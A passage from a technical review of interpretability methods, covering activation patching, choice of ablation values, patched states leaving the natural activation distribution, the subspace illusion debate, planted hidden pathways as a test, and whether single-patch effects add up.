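Suppose an experimenter runs the Colosseum prompt and, after layer 20, replaces the states at every position with those from the Eiffel Tower run. The later layers then receive exactly the same input as in the Eiffel Tower run, so the model outputs "Paris". All the activations from layer 20 onwards are within their normal distribution. But the same patch would work at any layer of any model, so it doesn't show where the model stores the location.

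Replacing the state at only one position does localise something. The model produced the inserted vector, but the surrounding states come from another prompt, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that they may be incompatible with it. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) describes a possible case. It uses synthetic sequences, each with a hidden state, a rationale and a claim about that state. Copying the vectors at the rationale's positions from one sequence into another should make the model claim one of the two sequences' states. In a small fraction of samples, the model instead claimed a state that belonged to neither. The paper suggests that the patch had created an out-of-distribution pattern, even though each vector in it came from a normal run.

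The mismatch disappears after the last layer, where the model predicts the next word from the last position alone. Copying that position's state there reproduces the source run's answer exactly, but it shows only that the state already contains the answer by that point.

A patch to one attention head's output changes the state by the difference between two outputs:

p = t + (aₛ − aₜ)

Here t is the target state, and aₛ and aₜ are the head's outputs in the source and target runs. Each term comes from a real run, but their sum may be a state that no real run produces. In the ring of months, suppose one head writes the horizontal coordinate and another writes the vertical one. Copying the second head's output from April into January gives (3, 3), the same point off the ring that a subspace patch produced.

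For a subspace patch, there is a limit to how far the result can stray. The patch moves the target along the chosen directions only, and the remaining difference from the source is at right angles to that movement. By Pythagoras' theorem,

‖p − t‖² + ‖p − s‖² = ‖s − t‖²

The point (3, 3) is 3 away from both January and April, which are about 4.2 apart. The squares of the two shorter distances add up to the square of the longer one (9 + 9 = 18). Because this is always true, a patched state is never further from the nearer of the two originals than about 71% of the distance between them. The limit no longer holds if the experimenter also scales up the change, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* notes that some experiments multiply a feature's value by as much as 15.

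| What the experimenter inserts | Could the model have produced the result? | What a large effect localises |
|---|---|---|
| Source states at every position | Yes, it is the source run | Nothing |
| A source state at one position | The vector yes, but perhaps not with these surroundings | A layer and position |
| One head's output from the source | The output yes, but perhaps not the new sum | A head |
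| The source's part along chosen directions | Perhaps not, even as a single vector | A subspace |
| A component's average output | Only if the average resembles real outputs | A component |
| Zeros or random noise | Usually not | Whatever the experimenter overwrites |

From the first row to the fourth, the patch replaces less of the model's state. A large effect therefore points to a smaller part of the model, but the patch can also conflict with more of what remains from the target run. As a result, more local patches tend to be less natural. Using prompts that differ in only one detail reduces this trade-off because it brings the source and target states closer together.

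Another way to ease the trade-off is to model the shape of the states. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* fits a curve to the states, replaces a state with a point on that curve, and moves the point along it. On the ring of months, this means changing the angle while keeping the distance from the centre at 3. The result stays on the fitted curve, but the method requires assuming that such a curve exists and estimating its shape.

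### What to insert when removing a component

To test whether a component is necessary, an experimenter has to replace its output with something. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that a transformer has no null value that means "no output". *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero arbitrary, since there is no reason to expect the later layers to treat it as neutral. For example, a head might write (3, 0) plus a small variation on every input, and the later layers might rely on the constant (3, 0). Zeroing the head then removes the constant as well as the variation.

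*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) prefers replacing activations with their means or with values from another input, because both methods remove the information that varies across a dataset and preserve the information that doesn't. Both also keep the model closer to its usual activations than zeros or noise do.

But the average of many natural vectors isn't necessarily natural. The average of the twelve months on the ring is the origin, which is a distance of 3 from each month. So *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) goes too far in saying that mean ablation keeps an intervention grounded in valid, in-distribution states. This is true only if the states cluster around their average.

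How the average is computed also matters. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) computes means over 20,000 samples, separately for each token position. It leaves the first position unchanged because attention heads may read from it when no other token stands out, which makes it more like part of the architecture than part of the text. Besides the usual replacements, the paper tests optimal ablation, which replaces a component's output with the constant that harms the model's performance least. That constant need not resemble the component's real outputs.

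A resampled value is one the component did produce, so it avoids the problem with averages. It can still conflict with the rest of the run, as any component patch can.

The choice of replacement value can change the result a great deal. *Through the Looking Glass* kept only a circuit (the set of components supposed to carry out a task) and replaced everything outside it. The model's prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases with zeros and in 3% with resampled values. Some components outside the circuit normally lower the score of the predicted word, so zeroing them can raise that score above its level in the intact model. The higher figure therefore does not show that zeros give the more accurate result.

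In other experiments, the choice of replacement value hardly matters. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the heads in GPT-2 small that take over when others fail, and the ranking stayed stable across zeros, means, resampled values and Gaussian noise matched to the heads' usual mean and spread. One likely reason for the difference is that replacing a candidate head leaves most of the model intact, whereas testing a circuit alone replaces most of the model.

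### Gaussian noise and swapped tokens

Denoising experiments involve a similar choice, because the experimenter has to corrupt a prompt before restoring parts of it. An early method added Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the key words, with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings themselves. A noised embedding is typically about 3.2 times as far from the average embedding as a real token's is (√(1 + 3²) ≈ 3.2). The alternative is to swap the key words for similar ones, as in the Colosseum prompt. Both methods restore activations from a normal run on the clean prompt, but the noise method inserts them into a run that started from unnatural embeddings.

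In 2023, Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on GPT-2 models. They used 145 pairs of factual prompts and restored five neighbouring feedforward blocks at a time in GPT-2 XL. With noise, the effect of restoring the blocks peaked clearly around layer 16, a pattern that had supported the view that the model recalls facts in its early-middle layers. With swapped tokens, the peak was much less noticeable. When they varied the number of restored blocks, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with swapped tokens.

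Their second test shows the disruption more directly. GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Attention heads called name movers attend to "Mary" and copy it. On clean prompts, these heads gave the correct name 0.58 of their attention on average. Adding noise to the second "John" split their attention between the two names, with 0.26 on the correct one and 0.21 on the other. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" instead makes "John" the right answer, and the heads attended to "John" as they normally would to "Mary".

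Zhang and Nanda then restored the earlier heads that largely determine what the name movers copy. This recovered the full logit difference after a token swap (1.04, where 1 is full recovery) but only about half of it after noise (0.49), apparently because the noise had also reached the name movers by other routes.

They call this evidence tentative and don't claim that results from noise are illusory. Noise doesn't always exaggerate effects, either. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, swapping tokens gave more concentrated effects than adding noise. They recommend swapping tokens where possible and using noise only when no matching prompt exists.

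Recent work mostly follows this advice. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), which studies transformers that write mathematical formulas, uses means, resampled values and swapped tokens instead of zeros or noise. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses zeros for its main experiments but repeats them with means as a check. However, *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that papers often leave the replacement value and the reference distribution implicit, although the outcome depends on both.

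### Why mixing coordinates can leave the normal range

The ring of months is hollow and covers little of the page, but patching can also take activations outside a solid shape. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues prove this for a filled disc.

Let the natural states be all the points within a distance r of a centre c. Take a source c + u and a target c + v, both in the disc, and build a patched state from the source's first coordinate and the target's second. Its offset from the centre is (u₁, v₂), so its squared distance from the centre is

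u₁² + v₂²

Because the source is in the disc, u₁² can be at most r², and the same is true of v₂². But u₁ and v₂ come from different points, so both can reach their maximum at once. If u = (r, 0) and v = (0, r), measured from the centre, the patched state is (r, r). Its distance from the centre is r√2, about 41% more than the radius.

This is the worst case. If both points are drawn uniformly at random from the disc, only about one patch in ten lands outside it. If they are drawn uniformly from the ring around the disc's edge, half the patches land outside the ring, half in the empty middle, and almost none on the ring itself.

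Grant and colleagues also show that the only convex shapes that avoid the problem entirely are boxes with sides parallel to the axes. A shape is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. If patching coordinates from one point of a shape into another always gives a point in the shape, then the shape contains every combination of the values that its coordinates can take separately. Any such combination can be built by starting from a point with the right first coordinate and copying in the others one at a time, each from a point that has the right value. Every step stays in the shape, so the final point is in it too. A convex shape that contains all these combinations must be a box.

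Boxes are the only safe convex shapes, though the paper's main text leaves out the convexity condition. Non-convex sets can also be safe. For example, the four corners of an axis-aligned square are safe because they contain every combination of their coordinates. A box must also line up with the directions that the experimenter patches. A square standing on one corner, with corners at (r, 0) and (0, r), fails in the same way as the disc when patched along the axes, but patches along its own sides never leave it. DAS could in principle find such directions, but its standard training optimizes a subspace to produce the right answers, not to keep states within their normal range.

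A subspace patch is therefore guaranteed to stay in range only if the possible values of the swapped part don't depend on the rest of the state. The same reasoning applies to whole-state patches if we join the vectors at all positions into one long vector. Copying the state at one position is safe if the states possible there don't depend on the states at the other positions, but in text they do. The theorem establishes only that some patches leave the range, not how many do or how far they go.

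### Four ways to measure the departure

Researchers measure how far a patch moves an activation from its normal distribution by comparing the patched activation with activations recorded at the same layer during unpatched runs. The common measures make different assumptions about how the unpatched activations are distributed.

The nearest-neighbour distance is the distance to the closest recorded state. It assumes no particular shape for the distribution, but it needs many recorded states, because in thousands of dimensions even an ordinary state can lie far from all the others. It also weights all directions equally, although changes in some directions may have no effect on the later layers while changes in others have a large effect.

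The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a state x lies from the mean, relative to the usual spread in that direction:

D(x)² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

μ is the mean of the recorded states and Σ is their covariance matrix. Using this distance assumes that the states form a single cloud, densest in the middle and shaped like a stretched ball. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) uses it to flag unusual patches in reward models, which score text instead of writing it. Liu computes it along the 200 directions in which states vary most and adds a penalty for anything outside them. In a bell-shaped cloud of 200 dimensions, an ordinary state has a distance of about 14 (the square root of 200), so a score is hard to interpret without comparing it to the scores of natural states.

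The local principal-component distance estimates how far a patched state lies from a surface that the recorded states are assumed to lie near. It takes the patched state's nearest neighbours among the recorded states, finds the few directions that account for most of the variation among them, and measures how far the patched state lies from the flat piece those directions define. Liu uses 30 neighbours and enough directions to account for 95% of the variation. The method assumes that the surface is smooth and that there are enough recorded states that the neighbours lie on a nearly flat part of it.

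The table applies these three measures to a ring with recorded states all the way round.

| Point | Nearest neighbour | Mahalanobis | Local principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| April, (0, 3) | 0 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Patched state, (3, 3) | 1.24 | 2 | 1.24 |
| Average of the ring, (0, 0) | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The empty centre has a smaller Mahalanobis distance than any real month, so a check based on that measure would miss a mean ablation that the other two would catch. Those two, distance to the nearest neighbour and distance from the local tangent, can give different results when few states have been recorded. If the researcher had recorded only the twelve months, a genuine state halfway between January and February would be 0.78 from its nearest neighbour but only 0.10 from the tangent at January.

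The score also depends on how local distance is defined. Grant and colleagues describe it in terms of the nearest recorded state, but their formula takes the smallest value over all recorded states. On the ring, that formula would give (3, 3) a score of zero because the point lies on January's tangent.

The earth mover's distance compares a set of patched states with a set of natural ones, rather than scoring a single state. When the sets are the same size, it pairs each patched state with a natural one so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible, and the result is that average. It doesn't assume that either set has a particular shape, but it relies on straight-line distance, and an average can hide a few extreme cases.

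All four measures use only the vectors at the patched location. A whole-state patch has a nearest-neighbour distance of zero if the source state is among the recorded states. Shuffling whole states between prompts also leaves the earth mover's distance at zero, even though every state is now surrounded by activations from a different prompt.

### Departures in real models

Grant and colleagues measured three kinds of intervention. The first, mean-difference patching, adds the difference between two conditions' average states. They tested it in Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a task about which attribute belongs to which entity, using 100 contexts and four token positions. The second replaced 2,000 states at layer 25 of the same model with an SAE's reconstructions. The third used a version of DAS to patch 1,000 states in a Llama-based model.

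Each altered state was meant to imitate a natural counterpart, such as the original state for an SAE reconstruction. Because any two samples of natural states differ somewhat, Grant and colleagues used the earth mover's distance between the reference states and these counterparts as a baseline. For all three interventions, the altered states lay further from the reference states than the counterparts did. They stress that this doesn't make the methods' conclusions wrong.

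The result shows that edits within a vector commonly take activations outside their normal distribution. The three interventions tested didn't include whole-state patches, so the result doesn't cover them. SAE reconstruction is the only one of the three that doesn't combine activations from two prompts, and its departure from the distribution comes entirely from the dictionary's error.

Some of the departure is avoidable. Grant and colleagues added a term to the DAS training that pulls each patched state towards the average of natural states with the intended values. A small weight on this term reduced the distance between patched and natural states and maintained accuracy. In a synthetic test with ten classes, training on this term alone reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. So subspaces that produce the same answers can move activations very different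 distances from natural states. However, if the natural states with the intended values lie on a curve, their average can lie off it, which is also a weakness of mean ablation.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* uses steering, patching and mean ablation to study how Gemma 3 27B rates its own answers, and reports that these interventions stayed within the natural activation distribution.

Comparing an altered state with natural states by distance, length or angle can reveal gross distortion but miss a small change in an unusual direction. Suppose the natural states are (100, 1, 0) and (100, −1, 0), which are 2 apart. An intervention that replaces the first with (100, 1, 1) moves it by only 1, barely changes its length and rotates it by less than one degree. But the third number is zero in every natural state, and a later layer might respond to a nonzero value there.

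## Whether out-of-distribution patches give wrong explanations

A patch can take a state outside the model's normal range without leading to a wrong explanation, because the abnormal part may not affect what the later layers compute. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* calls such a departure harmless. It calls a departure pernicious if the abnormal part activates a hidden pathway, so that the model produces the expected answer through a computation it doesn't normally perform.

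The simplest harmless departure is one that the next matrix cancels. Suppose a patch adds an unnatural vector v to the state h, and the next layer multiplies the result by a matrix W for which Wv = 0. Then

W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

and the product is the same as without v. The vectors that W cancels make up its null space. Grant and colleagues extend the idea to all the later layers together: a vector is behaviourally null if adding it to any natural state leaves the output unchanged.

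A departure can also have no effect on later layers because they respond only to coarse differences. Suppose two numbers in a state rise and fall together, so the model produces (1, 1) and (5, 5) but never (5, 1). Copying the second number from (1, 1) into (5, 5) gives (5, 1). If the later layers use only the sign of the second number, the output doesn't change, and the unusual combination doesn't cause a wrong conclusion about which directions those layers use.

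Whether a departure is harmless depends on the claim being made. If W has the weights (1, −1) and v is (2, 2), the two products, 2 and −2, cancel, so a claim about W's output is safe, but a claim about how much v's first number contributes to it is not. Most patching papers are meant to explain the model's own mechanism, and a hidden pathway is a serious problem for that purpose.

### Two successful patches, one hidden pathway

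Grant and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small network that takes a state of four numbers and feeds it to three units:

u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The score is the sum of the three. A score above zero means class A, and zero means class B. Each class has two natural states. The patch is meant to turn B into A by adding the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

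| State | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A, (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A, (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First B, (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second B, (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B patched, (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B patched, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of the A states, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

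Both patches succeed. The first works entirely through u₃, which is zero on every natural state, so its success isn't evidence of how the network normally recognises A. The second works through u₁, which takes exactly the value it has in the first natural A state. Only the first case fits Grant and colleagues' claim that the patch crosses the decision boundary solely by activating an off-manifold circuit. Both patched states are equally far from the nearest natural state (about 0.87), so a distance check couldn't distinguish the two cases.

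To confirm the diagnosis, they suggest moving each patched state to the nearest point in the convex hull of class A, the smallest convex shape that contains all of the class's natural states. Here, the hull is the line segment between the two A states, and both patched states move to its midpoint, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). The score there is 0, so the patch no longer produces an A. They take this as proof that the patch had its original effect because it moved the states away from the natural ones.

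But the midpoint is the average of class A, and the network doesn't classify it as A either. u₁ is active everywhere on one side of it and u₂ everywhere on the other, so it is the only point on the line with a score of zero. Any patch that landed there would therefore fail the check, including the second one, which used an ordinary unit. A hull contains every average of natural states, and an average can be unlike anything the model produces, as the centre of the ring of months is.

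A hidden pathway can also have effects that the experiment misses. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a number c set by the context. The score for A is now u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃, the score for B is always 0.25, and the score for C is u₃ + c − 1, with ties going to A. On natural states u₃ is zero, so C can't win unless c is above 1.25. After the first patch u₃ is 0.5, and C wins as soon as c is above 0.75. An experimenter who tested only contexts with c below 0.75 would record a success and miss this effect. The second patch leaves u₃ at zero and causes no such change. Grant and colleagues recommend testing patches in varied contexts but concede that nobody can test them all.

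### The subspace illusion

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes one way a subspace patch can use a hidden pathway. Its smallest example is a network that copies its input. The network maps a number x to the hidden state (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x.

The first hidden number is causally disconnected, meaning it varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning it could change the output but is always zero. Only the third carries the input to the output. The table shows what happens when we patch from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. All natural states lie on the line of points (x, 0, x), and the last column gives the patched state's distance from that line.

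| What the patch copies | Patched state | Output | Distance from the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number | (5, 0, 1) | 1 | 2.8 |
| Second number | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Third number | (1, 0, 5) | 5 | 2.8 |
| Part along (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 | 2.4 |
| Whole state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 | 0 |

Copying the first or second number alone has no effect on the output, but a patch along the direction that combines them changes the output as much as copying the third number does. The two runs differ along this direction because their first numbers differ. The patch spreads that difference over both numbers, which sets the dormant second number to 2. Someone who saw only the output could conclude that the network stores its input in this direction.

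Copying the third number also moves the state off the line, but only because the third number no longer matches the first. This mismatch is harmless because the output ignores the first number. The illusory patch leaves the state slightly closer to the line than this patch does.

The obvious place to look for disconnected directions in a transformer is inside a feedforward block. Each block in GPT-2 small computes 3,072 numbers, then multiplies them by a matrix that reduces them to 768, so at least 2,304 independent directions, three quarters of the total, have no effect on anything later.

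Makelov and colleagues tested such a block on the "John and Mary" task, in which GPT-2 small must finish a sentence with the name that appeared only once. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that the name movers in later layers use this signal. The feedforward block in layer 8 lies between the two groups but plays no significant part. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless used DAS to search the block for a direction that carries the signal, and evaluated that direction on sentences with new names, places and wording.

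In the results below, 0% means the patch left the model's preference for the right name unchanged, 100% means it removed the preference on average, and anything higher means it reversed the preference.

| Patch at the last token | Reduction in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feedforward activation, layer 8 | −8% | 0% |
| Direction found by DAS in that activation | 46.7% | 4.2% |
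| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found by DAS in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part name movers can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

In the feedforward block, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that can't influence the output by itself. Copying the whole activation slightly strengthened the right answer. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random matrices, which can't have learned anything about names.

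The direction in the residual stream passed the same test. Its cosine similarity with the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention was 0.78, even though DAS used no information about those heads. They argue that the residual stream is safer because everything the model has computed at a position passes through it. A signal can bypass a feedforward block, so the block's activations can vary without consequence.

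Makelov and colleagues found a stronger version of the effect for facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching one direction in a feedforward block could make the model output Rome as the Eiffel Tower's location, but the effect vanished when they removed the direction's disconnected part or copied the whole activation. This may explain why ROME edits work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact, as other researchers had found. ROME changes a fact by making a small edit to a feedforward block's output matrix. Makelov and colleagues show that these edits are approximately equivalent to interventions along one direction, so an edit could work by creating a new pathway.

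### Whether it is an illusion, and how common it is

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, agree that this geometry will be common in feedforward blocks but reject the word "illusion". Natural states vary in many directions, and there is no reason for that variation to avoid the directions that the next matrix cancels. They regard this overlap as simply a fact about how networks represent information.

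They also write that swapping interventions stay, by construction, on the surface of states that inputs can produce. In the copying network, the whole-state patch does stay on this surface, but both partial patches that change the output leave it, including the faithful one.

Their technical objection is that the test for an illusion also rejects the third hidden number, the direction Makelov and colleagues consider faithful. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so removing the disconnected part of (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). With this vector, the patching formula gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so four fifths of the effect seems to come from the disconnected part.

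The calculation is correct, but the patching formula replaces a component fully only if the direction has length one, and this vector's length is about 0.45. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales the vector, and claim that rescaling makes the result worse. But patching along the rescaled vector gives exactly 5, so the faithful direction passes the test. The illusory direction also passes, because removing its disconnected part leaves a vector that points the same way. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network. It is more informative in a real feedforward block, where the remaining part can point anywhere in 768 dimensions.

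Makelov and colleagues themselves say that the labels in the copying network are artificial, since rotating the hidden layer would make the illusory direction the faithful one. But they argue that the equivalent change of coordinates in a real model would have to mix a feedforward block's activations with the residual stream.

The objections to the evidence from real models are better. The direction in layer 8 flipped only 4.2% of answers, in a task where GPT-2 is right more than 90% of the time. Wu and colleagues would read that as a failure to find anything, and say their own studies routinely achieve much higher scores. They add that a reduction in preference can look large without meaning much. If the model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers this to 0.5025, the preference for that name falls by about 50%.

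In the experiment, unlike in that example, the model initially preferred the right name by about 33 to 1, so a reduction of 46.7% would leave odds of roughly 6 or 7 to 1. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually share a signal, so a single one responsible for half of the preference matters even if it can't change the answer. That seems right about mechanism, but a researcher who reported how many answers changed, as is usual, would not have been misled by this direction.

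The experiment on facts had a different weakness. It trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that DAS could succeed here by learning to return the source prompt's answer, which would not show how the model recalls facts. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) say in the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that the effect appears strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset. Atticus Geiger, who co-invented DAS, is an author of both the conference version and the reply.

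The two groups also agree on where GPT-2 small stores the position signal. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 changed the answer as predicted in about 70% of cases, compared with 4% for a direction in the feedforward activations. They traced most of the signal to the attention heads of layer 8. DAS was therefore misleading when applied to the feedforward activations, but comparing locations was enough to expose the problem.

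### Pathways planted on purpose

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful patches used the wrong mechanism. Liu and Minjie Chen avoided this problem in a September 2026 preprint by adding hidden pathways to four models: Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B. They ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations, most of them on two tasks. One task is to choose between "is" and "are" after a phrase like "The keys near the cabinet", and the other is to continue "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she".

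Each planted unit computes

a = ReLU(u·x − b)

where x is the input to a later feedforward block, u is a chosen direction and b is slightly more than the largest value that u·x reaches on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore zero on all of those prompts and the model's answers don't change. A patch that pushes x further along u activates it. If a patch succeeds with the pathways on, and switching them off reverses the answer, then it succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

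There were four kinds of pathway. The silent kind consisted of new units, the hijack kind drove one existing neuron, and the distributed kind drove 64. The in-range kind drove 128 neurons but kept each one within its normal range, so only their combination was unusual.

Liu and Chen then asked how well various measurements identify wrong-mechanism successes among successful interventions. They report the AUROC, the chance that a random wrong-mechanism success scores higher than a random genuine one. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

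Earlier work mostly used two distances, to the nearest natural state and to the local surface. Their AUROC never exceeded 0.62 on either task. On the pronoun task it was between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model, which means the patches that worked for the wrong reason tended to be closer to the natural states, as in the copying network. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the decision, while a patch that works for the right reason often requires a larger one. The Mahalanobis distance did better in some settings and worse in others.

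In their own test, they record the range of each feedforward neuron after the patch in natural runs that give the same answer. They then repeat the patched run while holding each of these neurons within its range, and measure how much of the model's preference disappears. In the three-unit network, natural A states never activate u₃, so holding it at zero reduces the first patched state's score from 0.5 to 0. The second patched state keeps its score of 0.25 because u₁ was already within its range.

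This test had an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 for the silent, hijack and distributed pathways in every model. The high scores are partly by design, because these pathways push individual units outside their range, which is what the test detects. Liu and Chen treat the result as a sanity check.

In-range pathways are harder to detect. In the three-unit network, natural A states have (u₁, u₂) at (0.25, 0) or (0, 0.5). A patched run with (0.25, 0.5) would be abnormal, although each value occurs naturally on its own. On pathways like this, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. Moving the later activations onto a local estimate of the natural surface before clamping them raised the AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.85 in both Pythia models and on Qwen's verb task, but it was still only 0.48 on Qwen's pronoun task.

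### Whole-state patches and optimised ones

A method that searches for a direction is much more likely to find a hidden pathway than one that copies a fixed state, because the search selects for anything that changes the answer. Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with a planted pathway of one of the three more visible kinds. On the pronoun task, the planted pathway supplied more than half of the model's preference in 81% to 100% of DAS's successes. On the verb task, where the model's own signal is stronger, this happened in at most 7% of successes in GPT-2 but up to 76% in Qwen.

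They also tried a restricted version of DAS that couldn't use the directions in which states vary most or the direction that DAS had found in the unmodified model. If those directions contain all the genuine signal, restricted DAS should fail, but it succeeded on roughly 8% to 26% of pronoun examples. Most of those successes depended on planted pathways.

A planted pathway shows what can go wrong but not how often, so Liu and Chen applied the clamping test to the unmodified models. They counted a successful patch as suspect if clamping removed more than a typical natural preference. No successful whole-state patch was suspect in any model or task. At most 0.2% of successful patches that add a difference between averages were suspect, and at most 0.8% of successful ordinary DAS patches.

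When the experimenters excluded only the most variable direction and the earlier DAS direction in Pythia-6.9B, restricted DAS succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples, and none of the 2,232 successes was suspect. The genuine signal probably covers more directions than they excluded.

In Qwen2.5-7B, however, 49 of 154 successes on the verb task were suspect with one such component excluded, and 47 of 155 with four excluded. With 32 excluded, there were only 55 successes, 2 of them suspect. All the suspect cases came from patches at the last token after layer 20, where whole-state patches produced none. Liu and Chen call them candidates because there is no way to confirm which mechanism an unmodified model used, and later layers may compensate for the clamping in ways that distort the measurement.

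The low figures for the other methods are reassuring only about pathways the test can detect. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of the wrong-mechanism successes that used the three detectable kinds of pathway, but at most 2.6% of those that used in-range pathways. The test also covers only feedforward neurons at the last token, so it would miss a pathway made of attention heads. This matters for whole-state patches because their main weakness is a mismatch with the surrounding tokens.

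The figures also don't settle the dispute between Makelov and Wu, because all of these patches were in the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues already considered relatively safe, while the disputed directions were inside feedforward blocks. But there is now direct evidence that whole-state patches and optimised ones differ in risk. A high success rate alone is weak evidence about the model's normal mechanism when the patch is optimised.

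### How far the remedies help

Grant and colleagues added a term to DAS training, the counterfactual-latent loss, which pulls patched states towards the average of natural states with the intended values. In a synthetic task, directions trained with this loss on one group of classes worked better on another group than directions trained only to produce the right answers. Performance on the new group was also worse when patched states were further from natural states during training. This is some evidence that keeping patched states close to natural ones helps a direction generalise.

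Grant and colleagues say that the loss only reduces the risk of hidden pathways, and Liu and Chen's results suggest that distance at the patched location is the wrong thing to reduce. The loss can also pull a patched state towards a bad target. In the three-unit network, the target would be the average of class A, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which the network classifies as B.

Penalising unusual activity after the patch is more promising. Liu and Chen trained DAS with a penalty that grows as later feedforward activations move away from those of natural runs with the intended answer. On the pronoun task in GPT-2, with the three visible kinds of pathway, the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%, but the share of successes that depended mainly on planted pathways fell from nearly all to under 5%.

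The penalty works only if DAS can reach the genuine signal. Combining the penalty with restricted DAS lowered the success rate, but 92% to 100% of the remaining successes still used planted pathways. The paper tested the penalty only on GPT-2, so how well it works in larger models is unknown.

Another precaution is to use resampled activations, but the literature disagrees about whether this is enough. Liu and Chen say that causal scrubbing, which tests a proposed explanation by resampling activations, is a way to stay on-distribution. Grant and colleagues list it among methods that deliberately introduce abnormal states. Both can be right, because a natural value can still conflict with the rest of the run. In the three-unit network, copying the second number of the second A state into the first A state gives (1, 1, 1, 0). Every number comes from a natural A state, but u₃, which is inactive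 on all natural states, rises to 1.

Resampling the whole state avoids this problem within the vector but does not isolate a direction. It is still a useful first check on a subspace patch at the same location. If the subspace patch has a large effect and the whole-state patch has none, as in GPT-2's feedforward block, the direction probably combines parts that normally have no effect or cancel out. A somewhat larger effect from the subspace patch is not suspicious in itself. For example, patching the direction that Makelov and colleagues judged faithful flipped 74.8% of answers, while patching the whole residual stream flipped 54.8%.

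## Whether the effects of separate patches add up

A single activation patch compares two runs of the same model, and the difference between them is real whether or not the model's components influence one another. Measuring that difference therefore does not require assuming that effects are additive. If removing an attention head lowers the logit difference by 0.3, that is the effect of removing it on that prompt, even if several other heads have partly compensated.

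Researchers assume that effects add up when they use the effects of single patches to draw a conclusion about several components at once, for example by summing them to predict the effect of a joint patch. A researcher who ranks all the heads and keeps the top 20 as "the circuit" similarly assumes that the heads that matter most separately also matter most together.

Subtracting one effect from another can also rely on the assumption that effects add up. In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain (2025) instructed small models to answer exam questions as, for example, an "Asian student" or a "good student". They measured the total effect of patching a component and its direct effect on the output, then subtracted the direct effect from the total to get the indirect effect through later layers. If the direct and indirect routes interact,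 this subtraction counts the whole interaction as part of the indirect effect. That probably doesn't matter for their main conclusion, which is about early feedforward blocks, because those blocks had almost no direct effect to subtract.

### Backups and joint needs

A made-up example with two heads, A and B, shows how the effects of single patches can mislead. Both heads are active on the clean prompt, where the score is 1, and inactive on the corrupted prompt, where it is 0. If the heads are independent, each adds 0.5 to the score. If they back each other up, the score is 1 whenever at least one is active. If the model needs both, the score is 1 only when both are active.

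| Relation | Direction | Patch A | Patch B | Sum | Patch both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Noising | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Independent | Denoising | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Backup | Noising | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Backup | Denoising | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Joint need | Noising | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Joint need | Denoising | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

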